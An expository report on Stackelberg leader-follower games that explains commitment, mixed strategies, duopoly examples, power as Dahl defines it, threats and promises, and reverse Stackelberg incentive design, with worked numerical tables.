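# Stackelberg leadership: commitment as power over an agent who responds optimally

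## Leaders, followers and best responses

A Stackelberg game, or leader–follower game, is a model of two agents who choose one after the other. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower sees this commitment and then does whatever is best for itself. The leader anticipates this response when choosing what to commit to. Economists first used the model for markets with very few sellers, and computer scientists have since used it to plan security patrols. The model also offers an account of power, because the leader changes what the follower does without forcing it or telling it anything false.

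The vocabulary comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. They can only bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each needs some view of what the other will do to decide sensibly what to hunt.

Formally, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A player is any agent with a choice to make, such as a person, a firm or a government. An action is one of the things a player can do, and a strategy is a complete plan of action. If a player chooses only once, without knowing the other player's choice, its strategies are simply its actions. A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome, with higher numbers for better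 outcomes. Payoffs can include the pleasure of winning or the discomfort of guilt, so they need not be monetary or selfish. Standard game theory has no common scale for comparing payoffs between players, so if an outcome gives one player 2 and another player 1, it does not follow that the first is better off.

### A game with four outcomes

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) introduces the subject with the following game. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

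| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that neither player can commit to anything and that each chooses without seeing the other's choice. This is the simultaneous game, in which "leader" is only a name for the player who picks the row. An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the other does. The expected payoff is an average over whatever is uncertain, and nothing is uncertain here. If the follower plays Left, the leader gets 1 from Up and 0 from Down. If the follower plays Right, the leader gets 3 from Up and 2 from Down. Up is therefore the leader's best response to either choice, which means that it strictly dominates Down. The follower's best response depends on what the leader plays. Its best response to Up is Left, which gives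 it 1 instead of 0, and its best response to Down is Right, which also gives it 1 instead of 0.

The follower can see the table too. It works out that the leader will play Up, and it plays Left. Both get 1.

This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each choice is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. No other cell is an equilibrium. At Up and Right the follower would gain by switching to Left, and at Down and Left either player would gain by switching. At Down and Right the follower has no reason to switch, but the leader could move to Up and collect 3 instead of 2. Down and Right is better for the leader than the equilibrium and no worse for the follower, but the players cannot reach it in the simultaneous game because the follower cannot trust the leader to play Down.

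Now suppose the leader can commit. In this report, a commitment is a choice, or a rule for choosing, that the leader cannot revoke and the follower can observe. If the leader commits to Up, the follower plays Left and both get 1, as before. If the leader commits to Down, the follower would get 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader prefers 2 to 1, so it commits to Down. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. They first work out what the last mover would do in each situation it might face, then work out which choice is best for the earlier mover given those responses.

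A leader can gain by committing to a dominated action because the commitment changes what the follower does. Up dominates Down because it gives the leader a higher payoff in each column, where the follower's choice is fixed. But when the follower sees the commitment and responds optimally, Up leads to the top left cell and Down leads to the bottom right. The leader is therefore choosing between those two cells, and its payoff is higher in the bottom right.

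Both halves of the definition of commitment are needed for this. If the leader merely announces that it will play Down and stays free to do otherwise, then, as Conitzer points out, it would always want to play Up after all, since Up brings it one more unit whatever the follower plays. A follower that believed the announcement and played Right would get 0. A follower that thinks one step ahead ignores the announcement and plays Left, so both players get 1 again. If instead the leader is bound to Down but the follower cannot know this, the follower still expects Up and plays Left. The leader then gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would get without binding itself.

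Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would see the version with commitment as a different game, not a different way of solving the same one, because it changes who moves when and what they know when they move. That seems right, and it means the leader's power comes from the order of moves and what the follower can see, rather than from outwitting the follower within the same game. Someone or something has to set that order and determine what the follower can see.

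The difference that commitment makes has two sides. The leader's gain is its payoff with commitment minus its payoff in the simultaneous game, here 2 − 1 = 1. The follower's loss is its payoff in the simultaneous game minus its payoff under the leader's commitment, here 1 − 1 = 0. (A leader that can commit to probabilities, and not only to a single action, can do better still in this game.)

### Von Stackelberg's two firms

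The follower is less lucky in the model's original application, duopoly, a market with two sellers. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the English translation of a 1934 book, started from a gap in the theory of prices. Economists had definite answers for markets with many competitors and for markets with a single seller, but they disagreed about everything in between. Duopoly is the smallest of these cases. Von Stackelberg's verb for a firm that adjusts itself to another is *sich richten*, which his translators render literally as "to orientate oneself". The economist Wassily Leontief had earlier translated it as "to follow", and the firm that adjusts is still called the follower.

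A simple case, with numbers that are not von Stackelberg's own, shows the mechanism. Two firms sell the same product. The price is 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If one firm produces *q* units and the other produces *r*, the first earns a margin of 30 − *q* − *r* − 6 on every unit, so its profit is

*q* × (24 − *q* − *r*).

For any given *r*, this profit is highest at *q* = (24 − *r*)/2, which is the firm's best response. The best response slopes downwards, with the firm cutting one unit for every two that the rival adds.

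If the firms choose at the same time, each firm's output in equilibrium is the best response to the other's. The only pair that qualifies is 8 and 8, since (24 − 8)/2 = 8. Total output is 16, the price is 14, and each firm earns 8 × 8 = 64. The French economist Augustin Cournot gave this solution for duopoly in 1838.

Suppose now that one firm can fix its output first, irrevocably and in plain view. It no longer takes the other's output as given, because it knows the formula by which the other will choose. Putting (24 − *q*)/2 in place of *r* turns the leader's profit into *q* × (12 − *q*/2), which is highest at *q* = 12. A few of the outputs it might consider, with what follows from each, are these:

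| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 13 | 70 | 49 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 36 |
| 14 | 5 | 11 | 70 | 25 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 16 |

The leader produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36. The leader's gain in this market is rather small, at 8, while the follower loses 28. These payoffs are sums of money, so we can at least compare the amounts, and most of what the follower loses does not go to the leader. Together the firms earn 108, down from 128, while their customers benefit by buying more units at a lower price.

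The leader again needs to be bound to its choice. Once the follower has settled on 6, the leader's best response is to cut its output from 12 to (24 − 6)/2 = 9, which would earn it 81. If the leader were free to do this, the follower would foresee the cut and produce 7.5, to which the leader's best response is 8.25, and so on in ever smaller steps towards 8 each. The follower therefore has no reason to believe in an output of 12 that the leader can take back, just as a follower has no reason to believe a mere announcement of Down.

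The arithmetic doesn't determine which of the two firms leads, and both would like to. If each produces 12, expecting the other to give way, total output is 24, the price falls to the unit cost of 6, and neither makes a profit. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg’s oligopoly theory*, traced the development of von Stackelberg's analysis, compared it with modern game theory and concluded that in a dynamic game the firms will arrive at the simultaneous-move outcome. On this view, leadership must come from something outside the market model, such as a factory that one firm has already built or a contract that it cannot escape.

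### Why leadership looks like power

The idea that an agent can gain power over others by restricting its own choices goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Insisting on that price achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, recorded where the seller can check it, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that he would refuse to pay it, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale accepts. The buyer gets his price by changing his own incentives and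 letting the seller see them, without lying or threatening harm.

Is this power in the ordinary sense? The usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), under which A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl gives two examples. A man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at a junction where most drivers go straight ahead orders them to turn, and they do, so he has power over them, at least in that role and over that behaviour.

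A leader appears to meet all of Dahl's additional conditions. A must act before B responds, and the leader commits before the follower chooses. A and B must also be connected, and here the connection is that the follower sees the commitment. When the leader bound itself in secret, there was no connection and the follower's behaviour did not change. Finally, B must act differently from how B would have acted otherwise. In the game of four outcomes, the follower plays Left without a commitment and Right if the leader commits to Down. In the duopoly, it makes 6 units instead of 8.

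Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. In his hypothetical example, a student of his has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 in 100 if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In the game of four outcomes, the follower is certain to play Right if the leader commits to Down, and certain not to if the leader makes no such commitment. The leader's power over that choice is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest value the measure can take.

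Later game-theoretic definitions of power support the same conclusion. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects several, including one from 1991 by the economist Pranab Bardhan that describes a leader almost exactly: A has power over B if A can alter the game so that B's equilibrium outcome changes.

Still, Dahl's definition fits these cases a little too easily. The follower who plays Right makes its best choice in the situation it faces and gets the same payoff of 1 that it would have had anyway. The firm that cuts its output to 6 also makes its best choice, but it earns 28 less. Dahl's definition counts both as subject to power because it depends on what B does, not on how B fares. This leaves two questions about any leader. The first is how much the leader gains from commitment, by which kinds of commitment, and at whose expense. The second is whether that gain amounts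 to power over the follower, or only to an advantage in a game that the follower is also playing as well as it can.

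## Committing to an action or to a set of probabilities

A leader moves before the follower, lets the follower see the move, and gives up the chance to change it. Moving earlier achieves nothing by itself. In matching pennies, each of two players turns a coin to heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and pays the follower 1 if they differ. If the leader sets its coin under a cup at noon and the follower sets its own at one o'clock, the follower still chooses without seeing the leader's coin, so this is still the simultaneous game.

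If the coin is under a glass instead of a cup, a follower that sees heads plays tails, and the leader loses 1 for certain. In the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game, each player chooses heads and tails with equal probability and both get 0 on average, so the leader's gain from committing to heads is −1. Showing the coin hurts the leader only because the leader can't change it afterward. If the leader could still turn it over, the follower would learn nothing useful from seeing it.

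Commitment can also be partial, falling anywhere between an empty announcement and full commitment. EPFL's *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment* describes a game from the work of Weber, a professor there. On the first day, a teacher announces what he will do on the third day and how committed he is to it. The student works on the second day, and the teacher acts after evaluating the result. The more committed the teacher is, the less his action can depend on the student's work.

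### Leading with a single action

In matching pennies one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so a visible choice is ruinous. Markets in which firms set prices are gentler. There the leader often does well, but the follower does better. Some invented numbers show why. Two firms make rival products at no cost. Each sells 8 units, minus one for every unit of its own price, plus one for every unit of the other firm's price. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* earns

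*p* × (8 − *p* + *r*),

and its best response is *p* = (8 + *r*)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, both charge 8 and earn 64. A leader that knows the follower's formula can expect to earn *p* × (12 − *p*/2), which is highest at *p* = 12. The follower then charges 10, sells 10 units and earns 100. The leader sells 6 units and earns 72.

The leader gains 8, as it did in the duopoly where the firms chose quantities. The follower lost 28 in that market but gains 36 here, because the best response runs in the opposite direction. A firm cuts its output when its rival produces more, but raises its price when its rival charges more. It raises its price by less than the rival did, so the follower ends up cheaper and takes customers from the leader. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to lead. Economists call this a first-mover disadvantage, although the leader is still better off than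 if neither firm led.

More generally, a leader need not lose by committing to one action if the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in single actions. It can commit to its own part of that equilibrium, and the follower will respond as it would have anyway (leaving ties aside for now). Sometimes this commitment helps the leader. The two stag hunters have one equilibrium in which both go for the stag and another in which both settle for hares. If one hunter visibly commits to the stag, the other will go for it too. A leader has no such equilibrium action to commit to in matching pennies, because in the only equilibrium each player has to be unpredictable.

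### Committing to probabilities

The leader in matching pennies can avoid its loss by committing to toss the coin. In a mixed commitment like this one, the leader commits to probabilities over actions, and the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. The follower does equally well with heads or tails against a fair toss, and the leader's expected payoff is again 0.

In the game with four outcomes, a mixed commitment lets the leader do more than recover a loss. If the leader plays Up, it gets 1 when the follower plays Left and 3 when the follower plays Right. If it plays Down, it gets 0 and 2 respectively. The follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. If the leader plays Up with probability *u*, the follower's expected payoff is *u* from Left and 1 − *u* from Right.

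| Probability of Up | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right | 2.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |

As long as the follower plays Right, the leader raises its own payoff by shifting probability from Down to Up. It can do this until *u* reaches one half, where the follower is indifferent. If the follower then plays Right, the leader gets 2.5. This outcome is the game's strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best commitment and the follower plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favour.

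The commitment that gives the leader an extra half unit also lowers the follower's payoff. When the leader committed to Down, the follower got one unit more from Right than from Left. The leader didn't need that margin to get the follower to play Right, and the new commitment removes it. The follower still plays Right but gets only 0.5. The leader's gain has risen from 1 to 1.5, and the follower's loss from 0 to 0.5.

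The leader loses this advantage if it tosses a coin to decide which single action to commit to, because the follower sees the result before choosing. The leader then gets 1 when the coin selects Up and 2 when it selects Down. The average is 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by always committing to Down. Conitzer points out that randomising in this way can never beat committing to the best single action.

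What could bind a leader to a probability? One draw reveals almost nothing about the odds behind it. The usual answer, which researchers first needed for patrol schedules, is that the leader acts every day and the follower watches for a long time before making its one choice. The leader can thus build a reputation for playing each action with a certain frequency. But then it can commit only to what the follower can see. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, worked out the consequences with games such as this one, where the leader picks the row:

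| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the simultaneous game, the leader plays a, which is best against either column, the follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can observe every action, the leader can commit to playing a and b with probability one half each. The follower then answers with A, and the leader gets 6.5. If the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d, the leader cannot build a reputation for playing b, because it would always do better to play a and the follower would not notice. The best the leader can do then is to play a and d half the time each while the follower splits its choices equally between A and B, which gives the leader 3.5.

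### Finding the best commitment

A short table is enough to find the best mixed commitment in the game with four outcomes. With more actions, trying out probabilities soon becomes impractical. A leader with ten actions can assign probabilities in steps of one hundredth in more than four trillion ways, and the best commitment may lie between the steps.

Conitzer describes a much faster method, which he and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. It replaces one hard problem with several easy ones. For each follower action, the method finds the most the leader can get from a commitment to which that action is a best response. It then selects the commitment that gives the leader the most overall.

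Each of these questions is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the leader's probabilities. For follower action *j*, the leader maximises its expected payoff against *j*, provided that the follower's expected payoff from *j* is at least as high as from any other action. The probabilities must also be at least 0 and add up to 1.

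The game of four outcomes needs two such programs. Write *u* for the probability of Up and *d* for the probability of Down.

- For Right, the leader maximises 3*u* + 2*d*. The follower gets *d* from Right and *u* from Left, so the condition is *d* ≥ *u*. This allows at most one half on Up, and the answer is 2.5.
- For Left, the leader maximises *u*, because Up pays it 1 and Down pays it 0. The condition is *u* ≥ *d*, and the answer is 1, at *u* = 1.

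The leader chooses the option worth 2.5. In larger games, some of the programs have no solution because no commitment makes the corresponding follower action a best response. Such an action is not inducible, and the leader can ignore it.

Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, and this method needs only one program per follower action. When Conitzer wrote, computer scientists knew of no comparably fast method for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A leader that can commit therefore has an easier calculation than a player in the simultaneous game, who has to find probabilities for both players that are best responses to each other.

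### The guarantee for a leader

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in two-player games a leader that chooses its probabilities well never does worse than in the simultaneous game. Their result is simplest for generic games, in which no payoffs coincide in a way that a tiny change would undo. A game with randomly drawn payoffs is generic with probability 1. In every generic game, the leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

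In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator picks a pair of actions according to known probabilities and tells each player only its own action. The probabilities form an equilibrium if each player does best by following its recommendation, given what that recommendation reveals about the other player's. Conitzer's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a tie or a loss is worth 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, so they tie a third of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1/3. A mediator can raise this to 1/2 by picking each of the six combinations that are not ties with probability 1/6, so that each player wins half the time.

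By committing to probabilities, a leader can get at least the payoff it would get in any correlated equilibrium. That payoff is an average over the recommendations the follower might receive, so at least one recommendation, *s*, must give the leader the average or more. Without the mediator, the leader can commit to the probabilities with which it would have played its actions whenever the follower heard *s*. Following *s* was a best response to those probabilities in the correlated equilibrium, and it still is, so the follower plays *s* and the leader gets at least the average. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which a player's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's, so the argument covers it too.

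In rock-paper-scissors, a follower that hears "Rock" knows the leader is playing Scissors or Paper with equal probability, so the leader commits to that mix. Rock is a best response, and it gives each player 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they would expect without a commitment.

The argument also requires the follower to play *s* even if other responses are equally good. In a generic game the leader can ensure this by changing its probabilities very slightly. If the game isn't generic, there may be no such change, and the leader has a range of possible payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that this range still compares favourably with the range in the simultaneous game, but that this guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

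The guarantee also makes extra options harmless to the leader. If the leader in the game of four outcomes did not have Up, the follower would expect Down and play Right, and the leader would get 2. Adding Up to the simultaneous game cuts the leader's payoff to 1, because the follower now expects Up. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, observe that a new action never reduces what a leader can achieve by commitment, since the leader can bind itself not to use it.

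### Why pure conflict leaves nothing to gain

In some games, a leader gets no more than the guarantee. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, so the follower's best response is always the worst one for the leader. The leader should therefore choose the commitment with the best worst case. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most a player can guarantee itself this way equals the least to which its opponent can hold it. Its payoff in the simultaneous game must be the same number, so an optimal commitment neither helps nor hurts. In matching pennies, a fair coin toss gives the leader an average payoff of 0 whether or not the follower knows in advance that the leader will choose this way.

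Leonardos and Melolidakis extended this to a somewhat wider class of games. In these, a player that benefits by changing only its own strategy never benefits the other, and if such a change makes no difference to one player, it makes none to the other. They also showed that a leader can gain in several other generalisations of zero-sum games. Hancart's *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) shows that a principal, such as an employer, gains nothing by committing to a mechanism governing an agent's choices if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's value function is continuous in the mechanism.

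A leader's gain thus depends on some common interest with the follower. In the game of four outcomes, the leader can steer the follower towards Right because the follower also prefers Right once Down is likely enough. In a zero-sum game, any response that benefits the follower hurts the leader by the same amount.

### The best commitment usually rests on a tie

If the leader in the game of four outcomes commits to playing Up and Down with probability one half each, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks Right, but only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if the follower picks Left, which is less than the 1 the leader would get without commitment.

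*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, June 2026) calls an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. It proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either a single action and stable or a mixture of two or more actions and unstable.

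The proof divides the leader's possible probabilities into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so a unique maximum must lie at a corner. If the leader's unique optimum is not a single action, it lies on a border with another region, where at least two actions are equally good for the follower. The leader's payoffs from those responses would match only by coincidence, which random payoffs rule out. In the game of four outcomes, the regions meet at one half, where the leader gets 2.5 from one response and 0.5 from the other.

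Bulinski and colleagues also asked whether the difference is usually too small to matter. They drew the leader's payoffs uniformly at random between −*W* and *W*, and found that the probability of a mixed optimum with a difference of at most *g* is no more than a constant times *g*/*W*. Mixed optima with tiny differences are therefore rare. Most games still might not have a large difference, because the optimal commitment may well be a single action.

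In finite games, a leader with a real advantage is nearly always in this position. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that if a single action is an optimal commitment in a non-degenerate game (one without the ties that generic games exclude), that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. The follower strictly prefers its response, so the leader could shift a little probability to any other action without changing that response. Because the commitment is optimal, no such shift can help the leader, so its action is already a best response. A leader that does better than in every Nash equilibrium must therefore be randomising, and by the 2026 theorem its optimal commitment is then almost certainly unstable. Committing to Down pays the leader 2, which is consistent with these results because Down is not optimal once mixtures are allowed. The results do not cover the duopoly,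 because a firm can choose any quantity and the follower adjusts to every small change.

The leader can avoid this problem by stopping slightly short of the tie. If it plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is the follower's only best response, and the leader gets 2.49. The leader therefore loses almost nothing by avoiding the tie if the follower always finds its best response. But the follower now gains only 0.02 by playing Right instead of Left. If it overlooks so small a difference, or if the leader has slightly misjudged the follower's payoffs, the follower may still play Left, and the leader then gets 0.49.

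A leader can secure a larger margin by accepting a lower payoff, and *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss. In its model, the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of its best, and the leader prepares for the worst of these choices. The bound depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest margin by which the leader can make any given follower action better for the follower than all the alternatives. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

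To achieve this, the leader puts most of the weight on its original optimum and a share δ/Δ on the commitment that most strongly favours the desired response. In the game of four outcomes, Down makes Right better than Left by one unit and Up does the same for Left, so Δ is 1. The leader moves a share δ of its weight from the even mixture to Down, and its payoff on the game's original scale falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − δ/2. To guard against a follower that ignores differences below 0.2, the leader plays Up with probability 0.4, which lowers its payoff by 0.1.

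So a leader gives up little by guarding against mistakes if it can make any follower action clearly attractive, but it may give up a lot if some actions are hard to induce. Gan and colleagues proved that even finding a close approximation to the best robust commitment is NP-hard, so no method is fast on all games unless many other hard problems also have fast solutions. They also built a game in which two simpler choices, the ordinary optimum and the most cautious commitment, both fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

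### How much a leader can gain

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the gain from an optimal mixed commitment is never negative. In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) studied how large this gain is. They distinguished the benefit of committing to a single action, the benefit of committing to probabilities, and the ratio between what the two achieve. For each, they examined the most extreme cases in various classes of games and the averages over randomly drawn games.

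No general limit on the gain exists below the full range of the leader's payoffs. The smallest case of a construction by Conitzer shows this, here with one set of numbers filled in:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.5 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.02, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Bottom is always better for the leader than Top. In the simultaneous game the follower expects Bottom and plays Left, so the leader gets 0.02. Committing to a single action doesn't help, since the follower answers Bottom with Left and Top with Middle. But if the leader commits to playing each with probability one half, Left and Middle are each worth only 0.375 to the follower, so it plays Right for 0.5 and the leader gets 0.995. We can bring the leader's gain as close to 1 as we like by replacing 0.01 and 0.02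 with smaller numbers. The follower prefers Right by a comfortable margin of 0.125, so the leader can gain almost the whole range of payoffs without relying on a tie.

Conitzer extended this game to any number of leader actions. In the larger versions, the leader gains nothing from commitment if there are even two actions that the follower cannot tell apart. He built other games in which the leader gets nothing from the simultaneous game but nearly everything once the follower can distinguish any of the leader's actions from the others. Typical games are less extreme. In his simulations, with 1,000 random games for each setting, the leader got most of the benefit of full commitment when the follower could only sort the leader's actions into two groups.

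The leader can gain a lot without making the follower worse off. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a sum between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, but the one who made it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each wants to claim slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one traveller commits to 100, the other will claim 99, so the leader gets 97 and the follower 101. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated the optimal mixed commitment for this game and found that it gives both travellers the same payoff, close to the best they could jointly achieve.

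*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) studies a contest in which two players divide their budgets among several battlefields. The paper identifies exactly when leading makes no difference to the equilibrium. When it does, the ratio between the leader's payoffs with and without commitment depends on the players' relative budgets. In one example, the follower also gains from the leader's optimal commitment.

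Sometimes the choice between two commitments matters to the follower but not to the leader. In one game that Leonardos and Melolidakis analyse, the leader has two optimal commitments, each worth 3.5 to it. One is an even mixture of two actions, which gives the follower 2.5, and the other is a single action, which gives the follower 1. A leader that can count on the follower to break ties in its favour is indifferent between them. A cautious leader has reason to prefer the single action, though it is worse for the follower, because the mixture leaves the follower with two equally good responses, one of which would cut the leader's payoff to 1.5.

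## Committing to a rule: threats, promises, payments and disclosure

A leader can commit to an action or a set of odds, but it can also make a conditional commitment, which is a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction and is a commitment to "a strategy for second move".

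The leader therefore commits first but acts last, so before acting it needs to know what the follower has done. If it cannot make the follower act first, it may still be able to demand a promise about what the follower will do and make the threat conditional on that promise.

A leader can benefit from acting last without committing to anything. In matching pennies, a leader that sees the follower's coin before turning its own will match it and win every time. It needs no rule, because it already wants to match. A conditional commitment matters when the leader would later prefer to do something other than what the rule requires.

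### Threats and promises

Schelling illustrates this with the following game, in which he only numbers the actions. The names here are for convenience.

| | Follower refuses | Follower complies |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is mild | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Leader is harsh | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

The follower gets one unit more by refusing, whatever the leader does, so the leader cannot induce it to comply by committing to either action or to any mixture of them. The leader's best unconditional commitment is to be mild, which gives it 2, the same payoff as in the simultaneous game.

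Now let the leader act second. Where it has not bound itself, it does whatever pays it best at that point.

| The leader's commitment | Follower's payoff from refusing | Follower's payoff from complying | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Refuse | 2 |
| Harsh if the follower refuses | 1 | 0 | Refuse | 1 |
| Mild if the follower complies | 5 | 4 | Refuse | 2 |
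| Both | 1 | 4 | Comply | 4 |

Being harsh after a refusal is a threat, and carrying it out gives the leader 1 instead of the 2 it would get by being mild. Being mild after compliance is a promise, and keeping it gives the leader 4 instead of the 5 it would get by being harsh. Neither works alone here. A follower that faces only the threat expects the leader to exploit its compliance, so it refuses and takes the punishment. With both, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 1. Schelling gives the example of spies and conspirators. Relentless pursuit won't make them come forward unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who do.

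Schelling thought it best to treat "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic, because the two so often come together. But the leader gives up nothing when a threat works, because the leader never has to carry it out, whereas the leader must keep a promise every time it works.

Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. The warning gives the trespasser true information without changing the landowner's incentives. If the landowner says he will shoot but would much rather not, he is making a threat. Assurances differ from promises in the same way. A shopkeeper who says she will be glad to serve you tomorrow is giving an assurance, since she would want to serve you regardless. Warnings and assurances can change what a poorly informed follower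 does, but they add nothing in a game where both players know all the payoffs.

Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that even threats with no "unless" in them have an underlying conditional form, and that they are meant to change the conditions under which the other agent decides.

### Which actions a rule can induce

A leader that wants the follower to take a certain action can commit to a chosen response to that action and to meeting every other action with whatever response hurts the follower most. The follower then compares what it gets by complying with the best it can get under punishment.

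Write *F*(*a*, *j*) for the follower's payoff when the leader plays *a* and the follower plays *j*. If the follower plays *j*, the leader can hold it to the smallest value of *F*(*a*, *j*) over all the leader's actions. The follower's best protection is the action for which this smallest value is largest:

floor = max over *j* of ( min over *a* of *F*(*a*, *j*) ).

The leader can induce action *j*, with *a* as its own response, exactly when *F*(*a*, *j*) is at least the floor. If *F*(*a*, *j*) is below the floor, the follower does better by taking its most protected action, whatever rule the leader announces. Otherwise, no other action gives the follower a higher payoff under the harshest rule.

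In Schelling's game, the leader can hold a refusing follower to 1 and a complying follower to 0, so the floor on the follower's payoff is 1. That rules out only the leader's favourite cell, where the follower complies, the leader is harsh and the follower gets 0. But the leader can get closer to that cell by randomising. Because it threatens to be harsh after a refusal, it can promise to be mild after compliance with a probability of only one quarter. The follower then expects 4 × 0.25 = 1 from complying, the same as from refusing, and the leader expects 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75. To avoid relying on a tie, the leader can raise the probability to 0.3, which gives the leader 4.7 and the follower 1.2, compared with the 5 the follower got in the simultaneous game.

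Chang and Luh, in *Derivation of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Single-Stage Stackelberg Games*, use the term "inducible region" for the set of outcomes that a leader can bring about. Finding the best rule then means working out this region and picking the leader's favourite point in it. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) uses punishment strategies to characterise the solutions, first for one follower and then for several.

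Engineers know this problem as the reverse Stackelberg game, or incentive design, and apply it to road tolls and electricity prices. In the survey by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, the leader announces a function from the follower's decision to its own. Their example has a leader that chooses a number *x* and a follower that chooses a number *y*. Each wants to keep its own cost low:

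- The leader's cost is (*y* − 5)² + *x*².
- The follower's cost is *x*² + *y*² − *xy*.

The leader would like *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, where its cost is zero. But if it fixes *x*, the follower chooses *y* = *x*/2, so setting *x* = 0 leads to *y* = 0. Groot and colleagues instead have the leader announce the rule *x* = 2*y* − 10. Substituting this into the follower's cost gives 3*y*² − 30*y* + 100, which is lowest at *y* = 5. If the follower moves to 4 or 6, its cost rises from 25 to 28.

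| | *x* | *y* | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Best fixed *x* | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Rule *x* = 2*y* − 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

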